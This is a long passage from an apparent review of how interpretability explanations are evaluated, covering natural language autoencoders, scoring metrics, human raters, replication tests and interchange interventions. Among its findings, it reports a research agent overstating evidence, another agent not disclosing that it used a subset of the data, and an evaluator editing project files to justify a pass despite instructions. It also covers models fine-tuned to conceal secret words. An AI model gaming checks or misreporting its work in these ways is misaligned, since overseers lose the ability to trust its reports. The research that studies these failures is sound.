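The most encouraging result concerns facts that Qwen can't readily state. Qwen had to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. It received either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations at several points in the document. Across 32 ways of phrasing each question, it was almost always more accurate with the descriptions. This is better evidence than the earlier tests that an NLA can add something to the text, at least for a reader like Qwen. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so the information was there for a good enough reader to find.

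Another test examined whether NLA descriptions reveal the cause of a wrong answer. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the right answer in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. Sometimes Qwen got the last question wrong because of the mark, and sometimes it would have given the same wrong answer anyway. The researchers distinguished the two cases by removing the mark and asking again. A judge model then tried to tell them apart from an NLA description of the activation at the last mark.

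Scores on this test improved during the first 100 training steps but not during the remaining 400, and no change to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that the activations contain little information about what the model would have done without the mark. If so, better training won't help much with claims about roles either, since those claims also concern what would happen if something were different.

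More training made some results worse. One test checked whether a description named a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without written reasoning, and another checked whether it identified the period of a book. Scores on both tests rose at first and then fell, while the reconstruction kept improving. Scores on other tests, such as finding a secret word, kept rising for most of training. The researchers suggest that descriptions lose information that helps the reconstruction little and gain information that helps it more, regardless of what a reader needs.

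Bazzani and Mossing also improved the method. Their best version reads activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a learned summary of earlier positions. For the last 50 training steps, its reward also depends on a judge model that checks its claims against the passage and likely continuations. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except lower sensitivity to concepts the researchers had injected into the activations. However, the judge does not check claims about the inner state of the model being described, so this stage doesn't make those more accurate.

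Applying a similar reward throughout training backfired, because the NLA made fewer errors largely by giving vaguer descriptions. For example, one passage announced an event of a Korean language programme and mentioned Cornell gift cards. The ordinary NLA described a student organisation at Berkeley and a Korean club at Loyola, both wrong. The NLA trained with the judge throughout described an "academic event or presentation announcement".

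A further experiment shows how copying can replace description. When the verbalizer received activations from 12 consecutive positions, it quoted an average of 11.2 tokens in a row from the passage, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor that read only the last 12 tokens of the passage, with no description, reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. Copying alone could therefore account for most of the score. So far, this doesn't seem to have made the descriptions less useful on the other tests.

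Compute is a separate obstacle, since an NLA generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. Whether this works depends on how widely the information is spread. A secret word that shows up mainly at one position becomes harder to detect in the average as the stretch gets longer. But when Qwen had invented a fact, averaging over the invented passage made the descriptions more likely to reveal the invention.

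### Describing differences between activations

An NLA describes everything in a vector at once, whereas an explanation of a circuit concerns one part of the computation. One way to isolate a part is to subtract one activation from another. Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether the descriptions still make sense after this subtraction, using the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models.

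The researchers first tested word analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They took the activation for "king", subtracted the one for "man", added the one for "woman", and had the NLA describe the result. The descriptions named the target word 80% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and almost never named the subtracted word. Because the NLA might have produced "queen" by free association from "woman", the researchers also looked only at analogies in which the third word's activation alone never led to the target. The descriptions still named the target 77% to 82% of the time. The text therefore reflects the vector's content, at least for single words, even if many of its details are invented.

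Next, the team subtracted a model's activations from those of a version fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. The prompts were neutral, yet the descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the fine-tuned versions. But not all of these matches were meaningful. For example, the NLAs often wrote "book" whatever the secret was, so finding it in the description for the version that concealed "book" proved little.

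Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, raised the share of descriptions that named secret words held out of training. The share rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The bonus requires known answers, so this stage needs labels, unlike ordinary NLA training.

The same subtraction might work for circuits. A researcher could run a model with and without a chosen group of neurons and have an NLA describe the difference in a later layer. This is untested, since Blasi Núñez and colleagues compared words and models, not ablations. The method would at least connect the text to particular components, but opposite effects could still cancel, and rescaling would hide the size of the change, as with activation oracles.

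## Can the scores be trusted?

A natural language autoencoder can reconstruct an activation well from text that is mostly false, so a good reconstruction score is weak evidence that the text is accurate. Methods for describing neurons and features use other scores, which test a description against the component's activations or the component's effect on the output. Researchers use these scores to compare methods, choose among candidate descriptions and train explainers. If a score misses some kind of error, the descriptions researchers choose with it are likely to contain that error.

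### What each score tests

Suppose a feature is active on names of cities in Texas. Scoring a description of it by simulation is slow, because a language model has to predict the feature's activation on every token. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) also uses two simpler tests. In one of them, detection, the language model receives the description and a mixture of texts, and has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. The description "texts about Texas" could pass this test, although the feature is inactive on most words in such texts.

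Fuzzing tests whether a description fits specific words in a text. A program highlights words in each text, sometimes the ones that activate the feature and sometimes others, and the language model judges whether the highlighted words fit the description. "Texts about Texas" might now fail, because the judge could wrongly accept "ranch" when it is highlighted. But in this version every text activates the feature somewhere, so the test can't detect when a description also fits texts that don't activate the feature.

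Generation tests measure the feature's activation on new inputs written to fit the description. The description "Dallas" would pass, because these tests don't check what else activates the feature.

These tests all measure how the component responds. To test how it affects the model's output, researchers amplify or suppress it and check whether the output changes as the description predicts. Feldhus and Kopf consider such tests the most rigorous. They also list surprisal scoring as a proxy for causal impact. This test measures whether a description makes relevant texts easier for a language model to predict. It seems a doubtful proxy because, as they describe it, it doesn't alter the component.

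| Score | Question | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Can a reader predict the activation on each token? | The description is too broad, but the test texts include few near misses |
| Detection | Can a reader tell which texts activate the component? | The description fits the right texts but the wrong words |
| Fuzzing | Can a reader tell which words activate it? | The description also fits texts on which the component is inactive |
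| Generation | Do new inputs that fit the description activate it? | The component also responds to other things |
| Effect on outputs | Does altering the component have the predicted effect? | The description is wrong about what activates the component |

### Too broad or too narrow

Oikarinen and colleagues give an example of how two tests can disagree. A vision neuron is active on pets, so among the test images it is active on two dogs and a cat but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall is the share of the active images that fit the description. Precision is the share of the images fitting the description that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU), the measure that Network Dissection used, is the number of images that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

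| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" passes the recall test because all three active images show animals, but it fails the precision test because the neuron is inactive on three of the six animals. "Dog" passes the precision test but fails the recall test. Only IoU ranks "pet" above both.

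In the most common test with human raters, people judge whether a description fits the images that activate a neuron most, which measures only recall. Generating new inputs measures something close to precision. Detection can measure both, but only if the inactive texts are well chosen. Suppose a neuron responds to names of cities in Texas, and one text in fifty mentions a city. Ten randomly chosen inactive texts will include an average of only 0.2 that mention a city, so "names of cities" will score almost as well as "names of cities in Texas". If the inactive texts mentioned Boston and Chicago, the broader description would fail.

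### Damaging the labels on purpose

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks on the metrics. They started with neurons whose best description they knew, along with labels marking the inputs that fit it. In the first check, they deleted half of these labels at random, as if the description were too narrow. In the second, they added wrong labels at random until the total number of labels doubled, as if the description were too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases.

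The checks covered real neurons from vision and language models and simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by at least 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every test. The table gives some of the results for real neurons.

| Metric | Score fell after deleting labels | Score fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
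| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, on top-activating and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, on a representative sample | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

AUC, which many detection and fuzzing tests use, is the chance that a random active input ranks above a random inactive one. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve).

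The failures mostly come from rare concepts. Suppose a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, and a description fits those 10 and 10 others. Half of the texts that fit the description don't activate the neuron. But accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999 and AUC only to 0.9995, because the 9,980 texts that neither activate the neuron nor fit the description raise both scores. Correlation falls to 0.71 and IoU to 0.5.

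These results also affect simulation. The simulation score is a correlation, which passes, but Bills et al. and Choi et al. calculate it largely on texts that activate the neuron strongly. This sampling makes the score behave more like recall, which explains much of why broad descriptions score too well.

A further test used neurons with a known function, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. The researchers scored every pairing of a neuron with a description and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked highest, with 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for guessing. Correlation did best, at 0.88, but reached only 0.66 when calculated on top-activating and random inputs. Cosine similarity reached 0.87 and AUPRC 0.84. The researchers recommend these three metrics but warn that cosine similarity depends heavily on a neuron's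 average activation.

Errors in real descriptions aren't random like those in the first two checks, but the results were almost the same when the team replaced the randomly added labels with those of an actual broader category. The evidence against using recall, accuracy or AUC alone is therefore strong. Passing the checks only means that a metric penalises these two kinds of error, and none of the checks covers claims about a component's role.

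### How much depends on the set-up

A sound metric is of little use if its score changes whenever someone repeats the test. Van der Ben and colleagues measured how much scores change between repeated tests for sparse autoencoder features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aiming for about 250 features per experiment. The metrics were simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score measures whether the clearest texts have the highest activations.

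The researchers changed one part of the procedure at a time:

- **Source of the texts.** They used a general collection called the Pile, web pages from C4, Wikipedia and computer code.
- **Draw.** They drew ten texts at random from the 100 that activated the feature most, five times over.
- **Explainer.** Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini wrote the description.
- **Wording.** Gemini Flash rewrote each description in three ways without changing its meaning.

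For each change, they calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here, $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in one feature's score when the procedure changes. An ICC of 1 means the change makes no difference, and values below 0.5 count as poor. Estimates can fall slightly below 0. Each cell gives the result for Pythia and then for Apertus.

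| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Apart from fuzzing, the scores are fairly robust to rewording but not to a new set of texts. For one feature, five draws of texts led to nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Some differences between sources may be real, since a feature could have a clear meaning in code and none in Wikipedia. But scores were also inconsistent between the Pile and C4, which are both general text.

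The team then compared these effects with the effect of choosing between three types of sparse autoencoder, which researchers often want to evaluate. For simulation on Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance from these five sources, the source of the texts for 38% and the type of autoencoder for 2%. These figures come from the paper's detailed table, but its main text gives 59% for the draw. The type of autoencoder contributed 15% for detection on Apertus and at most 3% in every other case. The percentages leave out differences between individual features.

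A small contribution from the autoencoder isn't a flaw in itself, because the three types may be about equally easy to interpret. But a paper that reports a small advantage for one type based on a single draw might have found the opposite with another draw.

However, the study probably overstates how unstable simulation usually is. The prompt printed in the paper asks for one prediction per text, not one per token, so each correlation may depend on very few numbers. The average simulation score on Pythia also ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 between draws. If the draws differed only by chance, and independently for each feature, averaging over more than 200 features should have cancelled out most of this variation, so something else about the draws probably differed. Fuzzing's poor results may have a simpler cause. Its average score on Pythia was always between 0.53 and 0.57, and chance is 0.5,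 so there was little room for consistent differences between features.

Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the test with several draws and reporting how well the results agree. This matters most when someone uses the scores to pick individual features or descriptions. The ten features with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as expected by chance. When a procedure keeps the best of 20 descriptions, that description may also suit the particular set of texts better than it suits the component.

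### Paying people to check

Human raters can replace the language model as judge, but they are expensive. The usual human test is affordable because it shows people only the images that activate a neuron most. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) aims instead to estimate the correlation over a whole image collection. Having three people label every image would cost about $600 per description.

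Labeling a random sample of images would take less work, but most descriptions fit so few images that the sample might contain none of them. The researchers therefore used SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image, to guess which images show the concept. They sampled an image more often if the neuron's activation and the SigLIP score were both far from average. To avoid biasing the estimate, they gave less weight to images that were more likely to be sampled. This method matched the accuracy of random sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels.

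Mistakes by raters were the other difficulty. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images, one worker with that error rate would find about 9 of them and wrongly mark about 1,300 others. The team handled this with Bayes' rule. If an image has a 1% chance of containing the concept before anyone looks, and two raters both say yes, the probability becomes

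$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} = 0.31$$

A majority vote would have treated the concept as certainly present. A second version takes each image's starting probability from SigLIP instead of using 1% for every image, which cut the cost by another factor of about five. Testing 1,000 descriptions cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000.

Five methods produced those descriptions, each for 100 neurons in each of two image classifiers. For each description, two raters looked at each of 90 images.

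| Method | How it finds a description | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fits concepts to the neuron's full range of activations (here, only one concept) | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | Compares activations with an image-and-text model's scores for a list of concepts | 0.16 |
| MAIA | A language model runs experiments on the neuron | 0.12 |
| INVERT | Picks the image category that gives the highest AUC | 0.12 |
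| Describe-and-Dissect | A language model describes the images that activate the neuron most | 0.12 |

The two methods based on language models did no better than the simpler ones. The researchers suggest that the language-model methods focus on the strongest activations, which makes their descriptions too specific, and that the quality of the descriptions varies more from neuron to neuron. This fits the sanity check results, since a method that uses only top-activating images has no information about lower activations.

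Linear Explanations, the winner, may have had an advantage, because members of the same team developed it and the version they tested uses SigLIP, which also helped choose the images for the raters. It still came first on both networks when the team pooled the ratings without SigLIP, but its lead was smaller. The study covers only late layers of two vision models, and non-expert raters may favour simple concepts. All the correlations are also low. Even the best method's correlation of 0.19 means that its descriptions account for only about 4% (0.19 squared) of the variation in a typical neuron's activation, though mistakes by raters probably reduce the figure.

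### Good scores for random networks

If a score measures what a network has learned, it should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on each trained model and on versions with random weights. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word had a different input each time. They used Llama 3.1 70B to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and to judge the descriptions by fuzzing.

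In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. A random network can score well because it still carries information about which word it received. For example, a feature that is active only on the word "span" is easy to describe and score.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers covered more tokens, which suggests more abstract concepts, while features in the random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens in every layer. The researchers conclude that a high average score doesn't show that sparse autoencoders have found something interesting, but they don't claim that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models.

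Heap and colleagues cite two earlier studies with different results. In Anthropic's 2023 work on a one-layer model, the scores clearly separated trained from random weights. In a study of models trained on chess games, autoencoders recovered much more structure from trained models than from random ones. Model size may be part of the reason, because Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models. Chess may differ from language because many words and ideas in text are rare, while a useful chess concept need not be.

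In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. Descriptions of this version's features averaged 0.88 on a detection test, compared with 0.90 for a normal autoencoder.

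This evidence is weaker than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a different, useful direction. More importantly, the encoder could still learn to activate features on meaningful texts. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. This comparison is more relevant to descriptions of what activates a feature, and here the score does seem to distinguish learned features from random ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not of sparse autoencoders as such.

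Scores that use human labels for the inputs may be more trustworthy. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), scores that match features to concepts marked in images fell sharply when an untrained autoencoder or random activations replaced a trained autoencoder. Another measure, CKNNA, was instead higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones.

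A high score for a random network can be accurate, since the feature may be active on "span", as described. But the score doesn't show whether training produced the feature or whether the network uses it. For a circuit, that evidence has to come from attribution and ablation.

### When one language model judges another

Detection, fuzzing, simulation and purity all depend on how a language model reads the description, and often the same model wrote it. In the benchmark SAEBench, for example, one model writes each description and predicts activations from it, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). The studies by Heap and colleagues and by van der Ben and colleagues also used one model for both tasks, at least in part.

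Scores may be misleading when the same model writes and judges the descriptions. A model might describe a feature as "legal contexts" and then, when judging, apply the phrase to the same odd mixture of texts that led it to choose those words, while a person would expect something else. Van der Ben and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. Gemini Flash both rewrote the descriptions and scored them, so their results may understate how much the wording matters.

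The judge's own abilities can also raise or lower a score. Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high simulation score may reflect the simulator's skill at recognising patterns more than the quality of the description. They also ask whether language models prefer simple concepts, such as names of cities, and miss relationships, such as subject-verb agreement. If the judge has the same preference, a correct description of an agreement neuron could score lower than a simpler one that is wrong. A correct description may also score badly because the judge can't apply it. For example, a neuron might track the number of characters in a line, which language models often count poorly.

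Changing the judge can change the scores substantially, as it did for the descriptions by Choi and colleagues. Van der Ben and colleagues used a single judge throughout, so their estimates of instability don't include variation between judges.

Using a different model as judge would remove the effect of biases specific to one model, though models trained on similar text probably share many biases. A useful control would be to score each component with a description written for another component. If the judge still did well, most of the score would come from predictions it could make from the texts without the right description. Generating new inputs reduces the dependence on a judge, because the network under study supplies the activations. However, a language model still has to write those inputs, and tests of a component's effect usually need a language model to decide whether the new output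 matches the description.

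## Does agreement with human experts show that a description is right?

When Arora and colleagues compared ADAG's descriptions with an expert's, a simulator scored both, so either could score higher. A replication test instead treats the human account as correct. Researchers give a program a circuit that people have already analysed and count how often its descriptions match the published ones. Published accounts cover each component's role, which simulation and detection don't test. But a program can lose marks for correcting a mistake in the published account, and its descriptions can match simply because it has memorised that account.

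### Three ways to count matches

Haklay and colleagues tested their agent and their single-pass baseline this way on six published circuits. They ran the descriptions three times and grouped each set of descriptions five times, then averaged three measures over the runs:

- **Component functionality accuracy** is the share of components whose description the judge model, GPT-5, matches to the right published group.
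- **Cluster functionality accuracy** applies the same test to the descriptions of whole groups.
- **Component assignment accuracy** ignores the descriptions. A program pairs the machine's groups with the published ones in whichever way makes the most components agree, then reports the share that agree.

For the second measure, suppose that the machine forms $m$ groups and that group $j$ has $n_j$ components. The judge reads the group's description and picks the published group that fits it best. If $h_j$ of the components really belong to that published group, then

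$$\text{cluster functionality accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{h_1}{n_1} + \cdots + \frac{h_m}{n_m}\right)$$

Suppose the published account has three "name movers", which copy the right name to the end of the sentence, and two "inhibition heads", which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. A program puts two name movers and an inhibition head in one group, described as copying names, and the other two heads in a second group, described as blocking the repeated name. The first description fits two of the three heads in its group and the second fits one of two, so cluster functionality accuracy is $(2/3 + 1/2)/2 = 0.58$. Assignment accuracy is $3/5 = 0.6$. If the program had swapped the two descriptions, cluster functionality accuracy would fall to 0.42, but assignment accuracy would stay at 0.6.

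### Mistakes and gaps in the answer key

One disagreement was about a head in layer 2 of Pythia-160M. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) had labelled it a previous-token head, one that copies information from the token just before. The agent's experiments didn't consistently show this, so Haklay and colleagues checked the head on 150 examples of general text. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. That is probably far above chance, and the head may behave more regularly on the sentences in the original study, so the label has some basis. But if programs are scored on agreement with the experts, one that reported the inconsistency could score worse than one that repeated the label.

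A larger group raised similar doubts. In the circuit that LLaMA-7B uses to recall which object is in a box, the published account lists 40 "value fetchers", heads that find the right object and copy it to the end of the prompt. Haklay and colleagues tested all 40 on 500 examples. Only 12 attended most to the right object more than half the time. Three heads show the range:

| Head | Attended most to the right object | Output most favoured a wrong object from the prompt |
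|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, head 3 | 89% | 2% |
| Layer 24, head 5 | 17% | 66% |
| Layer 14, head 13 | 2% | 0% |

The team also replaced each head's output with its output on a different prompt. For every head, this made the right object noticeably more likely in at most 18% of examples, so it seems that few of the heads lower the right object's probability. But the percentage would also be low for a head that had no effect.

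Other accounts are openly incomplete. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the original analysis of the GPT-2 Small circuit that names the recipient of a gift, lists several components that its team did not understand, including the inhibition heads, whose attention patterns the team could not explain. The circuit also contains two "negative" heads that lower the right name's score, possibly to hedge against confident errors. *Copy Suppression* (2023) later gave a more specific account, in which these heads lower the score of a word in the text when earlier components already promote it. When the researchers replaced the signal that the negative heads receive from the name movers, the heads almost stopped singling out the right name. This more precise description would not score any higher if it were graded on agreement with the 2022 analysis.

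Expert labels for single features can be too vague to check a program's descriptions against. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examined 722 features that experts had labelled by hand. The experts used only 235 different labels, averaging about three words each, and gave 101 features the label "plural nouns". A program could agree with the experts on all 101 without identifying any difference between them.

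Experts also disagree with each other. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, had three interpretability researchers judge whether machine-written explanations fitted sparse autoencoder features and, if not, what had gone wrong. Cohen's kappa between pairs of researchers ranged from 0.48 to 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers disagreed mainly over whether a feature was well explained or had no coherent pattern to explain.

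Reading the machine's summary first also affected one expert's judgement. For one feature, this expert read the summary "missing", found little sign of that idea in the example texts and rejected the summary. On a second look, the expert noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two other judgements in the same way. The two experts who studied the examples first showed no such effect. Three reversals by one person are weak evidence, but they are a reason to collect human labels before the experts see the machine's.

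### Remembering the answer

A model that has read the published account of a circuit may be able to match it without analysing the circuit. Haklay and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind both of their systems, the name of the gift circuit and one example sentence, without web access. Claude placed 16 of the circuit's 18 heads in their published groups, by layer and head number. It omitted the two negative heads and added two wrong entries. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled part of the circuit. Because the agent's instructions identify each head by number, Claude could have directly used what it remembered.

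Claude already knew most of the published account, but this was easy to miss. It never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis, and most of its descriptions avoided the original paper's terms, although the single-pass system called one head a "name mover". Neither system reproduced the published account perfectly.

When the key has only a few groups, a sensible guess about how a model might do the task can also score well without any experiments. Claude said that it didn't recognise the circuit for objects in boxes, yet it proposed a sequence of steps much like the published one.

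To find out how much Claude relied on memory, the team corrupted its experimental results for the gift circuit. For each result, such as a head's attention weights, a program made a randomly shuffled copy and gave Claude a mixture:

$$\text{result} = (1 - \alpha) \times \text{original} + \alpha \times \text{shuffled}$$

Noise barely changed accuracy until $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, when accuracy fell substantially for both systems. The noise wouldn't have mattered if Claude were only reciting, so both systems did use the evidence.

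That flat stretch could come from memory, but the pattern could also still have been visible. Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and almost none on any other word. With $\alpha = 0.6$, "Mary" keeps about 0.32 and a random word gets about 0.48. This is misleading on one prompt, but over ten prompts the random word keeps changing while the right name always gets about 0.32, so a careful reader could still work out what the head does.

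The drop at high noise doesn't rule out memory either. The agent has instructions to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so it might use a remembered answer to interpret results that fit, and abandon that answer when the results become meaningless. A more direct test would hide the head numbers or use a circuit that no one has written about.

Khan and colleagues took the second approach with their small transformers. They left out the two versions of the gift task in the collection they built on, because an agent might remember the answer. For their Llama case, they chose a circuit from a paper that appeared after the commercial models' reported training cut-offs. Agents with web access can also look up the answer during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, warns that this has inflated scores even on benchmarks that started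 out free of leaked answers.

### Swapping heads instead of using a key

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no published account. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (the KQ circuit) and another that determines what it writes to the residual stream (the OV circuit). The test swaps each set separately and defines the distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ as

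$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \frac12\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

Here, JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after the swap. It is 0 if the swap doesn't change these probabilities. If the two swaps give divergences of 0.04 and 0.09, the distance is $(0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25$.

The team measured every pair of heads in a circuit on 40 prompts, then used the distances to score groupings. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. Its silhouette score is

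$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

so a head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.25$ scores 0.6. A head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The table gives averages over all the heads in a circuit. For the two automatic systems, it shows the mean over runs, with the best run in brackets.

| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | Single-pass | Correlation with expert agreement |
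|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient of a gift, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| The same, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

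The automatic groups were more coherent than random ones on every circuit, but usually less coherent than the published ones. On the colours task, even the published groups scored close to zero, so either the heads there don't form clear groups or the swap doesn't detect what they share.

The last column gives the Kendall correlation between the silhouette score and component assignment accuracy. It is 1 if both measures rank the groupings in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The correlation is clearly positive on four circuits, so a researcher without an answer key could reasonably use the silhouette score to choose among several runs. The exception is Pythia-160M, where four of the seven published groups contain a single head, which leaves little similarity within groups to measure.

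A small distance doesn't always mean a shared function. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports swapping 80 heads, one at a time, between pairs of similar layers in GPT-2 Medium, and every swap changed the output very little (KL divergence below 0.005). The heads may have been doing similar jobs, or each may have mattered too little for a swap to have a noticeable effect. Heads in a circuit should be less prone to this problem, because researchers selected them for their effect. A large distance doesn't always mean different functions either. Two heads with the same role in layers far apart receive different inputs, so exchanging their weights could disrupt the model.

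The swap test measures only how well a program groups the heads. A program that correctly grouped the name movers but described them as heads that count commas would get the same score as one that described them correctly. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and apply it only to attention heads, not to MLP blocks or neurons.

### Running the code behind a conclusion

Neither a published answer nor a coherent grouping shows how a program reached its conclusion. In the comparison by Khan and colleagues, for example, Claude Code correctly identified as many tasks as HyVE but often skipped interventions.

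In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) check the research process by running the code. Their evaluator, MechEvalAgent, receives a project's plan, code, data and report. It checks whether the conclusions follow from the results and whether the findings hold for another model or new data. It also reruns the experiments in a fresh session without the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. The team tried it on 30 interpretability projects: ten in which an AI agent replicated a known result, ten in which an agent investigated an open question, and ten written by people.

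In a replication of the gift circuit, the research agent concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis it had been given. But when the agent tested its circuit, the score was −4.2% of the full model's, so the circuit had failed to reproduce the behaviour. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent may have remembered the published finding. A judge that compared only the agent's conclusion with the original paper could easily have marked it correct.

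In a project on how models recognise unanswerable questions, an agent claimed that its proposed circuit was important, even though ablating it had only 0.73 times the effect of a random ablation. In another project, on acronyms, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples. Rerunning the analysis on the full dataset gave 0.72. Using fewer examples hadn't inflated the correlation, but a reader of the report couldn't have known that the agent had done so.

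Three members of the MechEvalAgent team reviewed the projects with the same checklist, one reviewer per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on over 80% of the checks. It found 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 more. When the evaluator read only the report, or could read the code but not run it, agreement fell to about 45%. This is good evidence that running the code helps, although the reviewers also designed the evaluator.

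Over 90% of the projects failed at least one reproducibility check, but this figure overstates how serious the problems were. The team ran the evaluator three times and counted a check as failed if any run failed it, and some checks concern minor faults such as duplicated code. The evaluator also made mistakes. In early runs, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to.

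Rerunning an experiment can confirm its result, but it can't show which description is right if the result fits more than one. For example, if ablating a head lowers the score of "Mary", the head could be copying the recipient's name or the first name in the sentence.

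## How can rival accounts of one mechanism be told apart?

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It might compute $a + b$ first and then add $c$, or start with $b + c$ and then add $a$. Both accounts predict the right answer for every input, so checking the network's answers can't separate them. Deleting the unit that holds the intermediate sum would lower accuracy under either account, so a drop in accuracy can't either.

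### Swapping in a value from another input

An interchange intervention can distinguish rival accounts of one mechanism. It is activation patching with the added requirement that each account predict the exact output after the patch. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with this adding network.

Suppose the network is processing (1, 2, 3), and the researcher replaces the unit's activation with the one from (4, 5, 7). If the unit holds $a + b$, the network adds 4 + 5 to the original $c$, which is 3, and outputs 12. If the unit holds $b + c$, the network adds 5 + 7 to the original $a$, which is 1, and outputs 13.

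| What the unit holds | Answer after inserting from (4, 5, 7) | Answer after inserting from (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 12 |
| $b + c$ | 13 | 12 |
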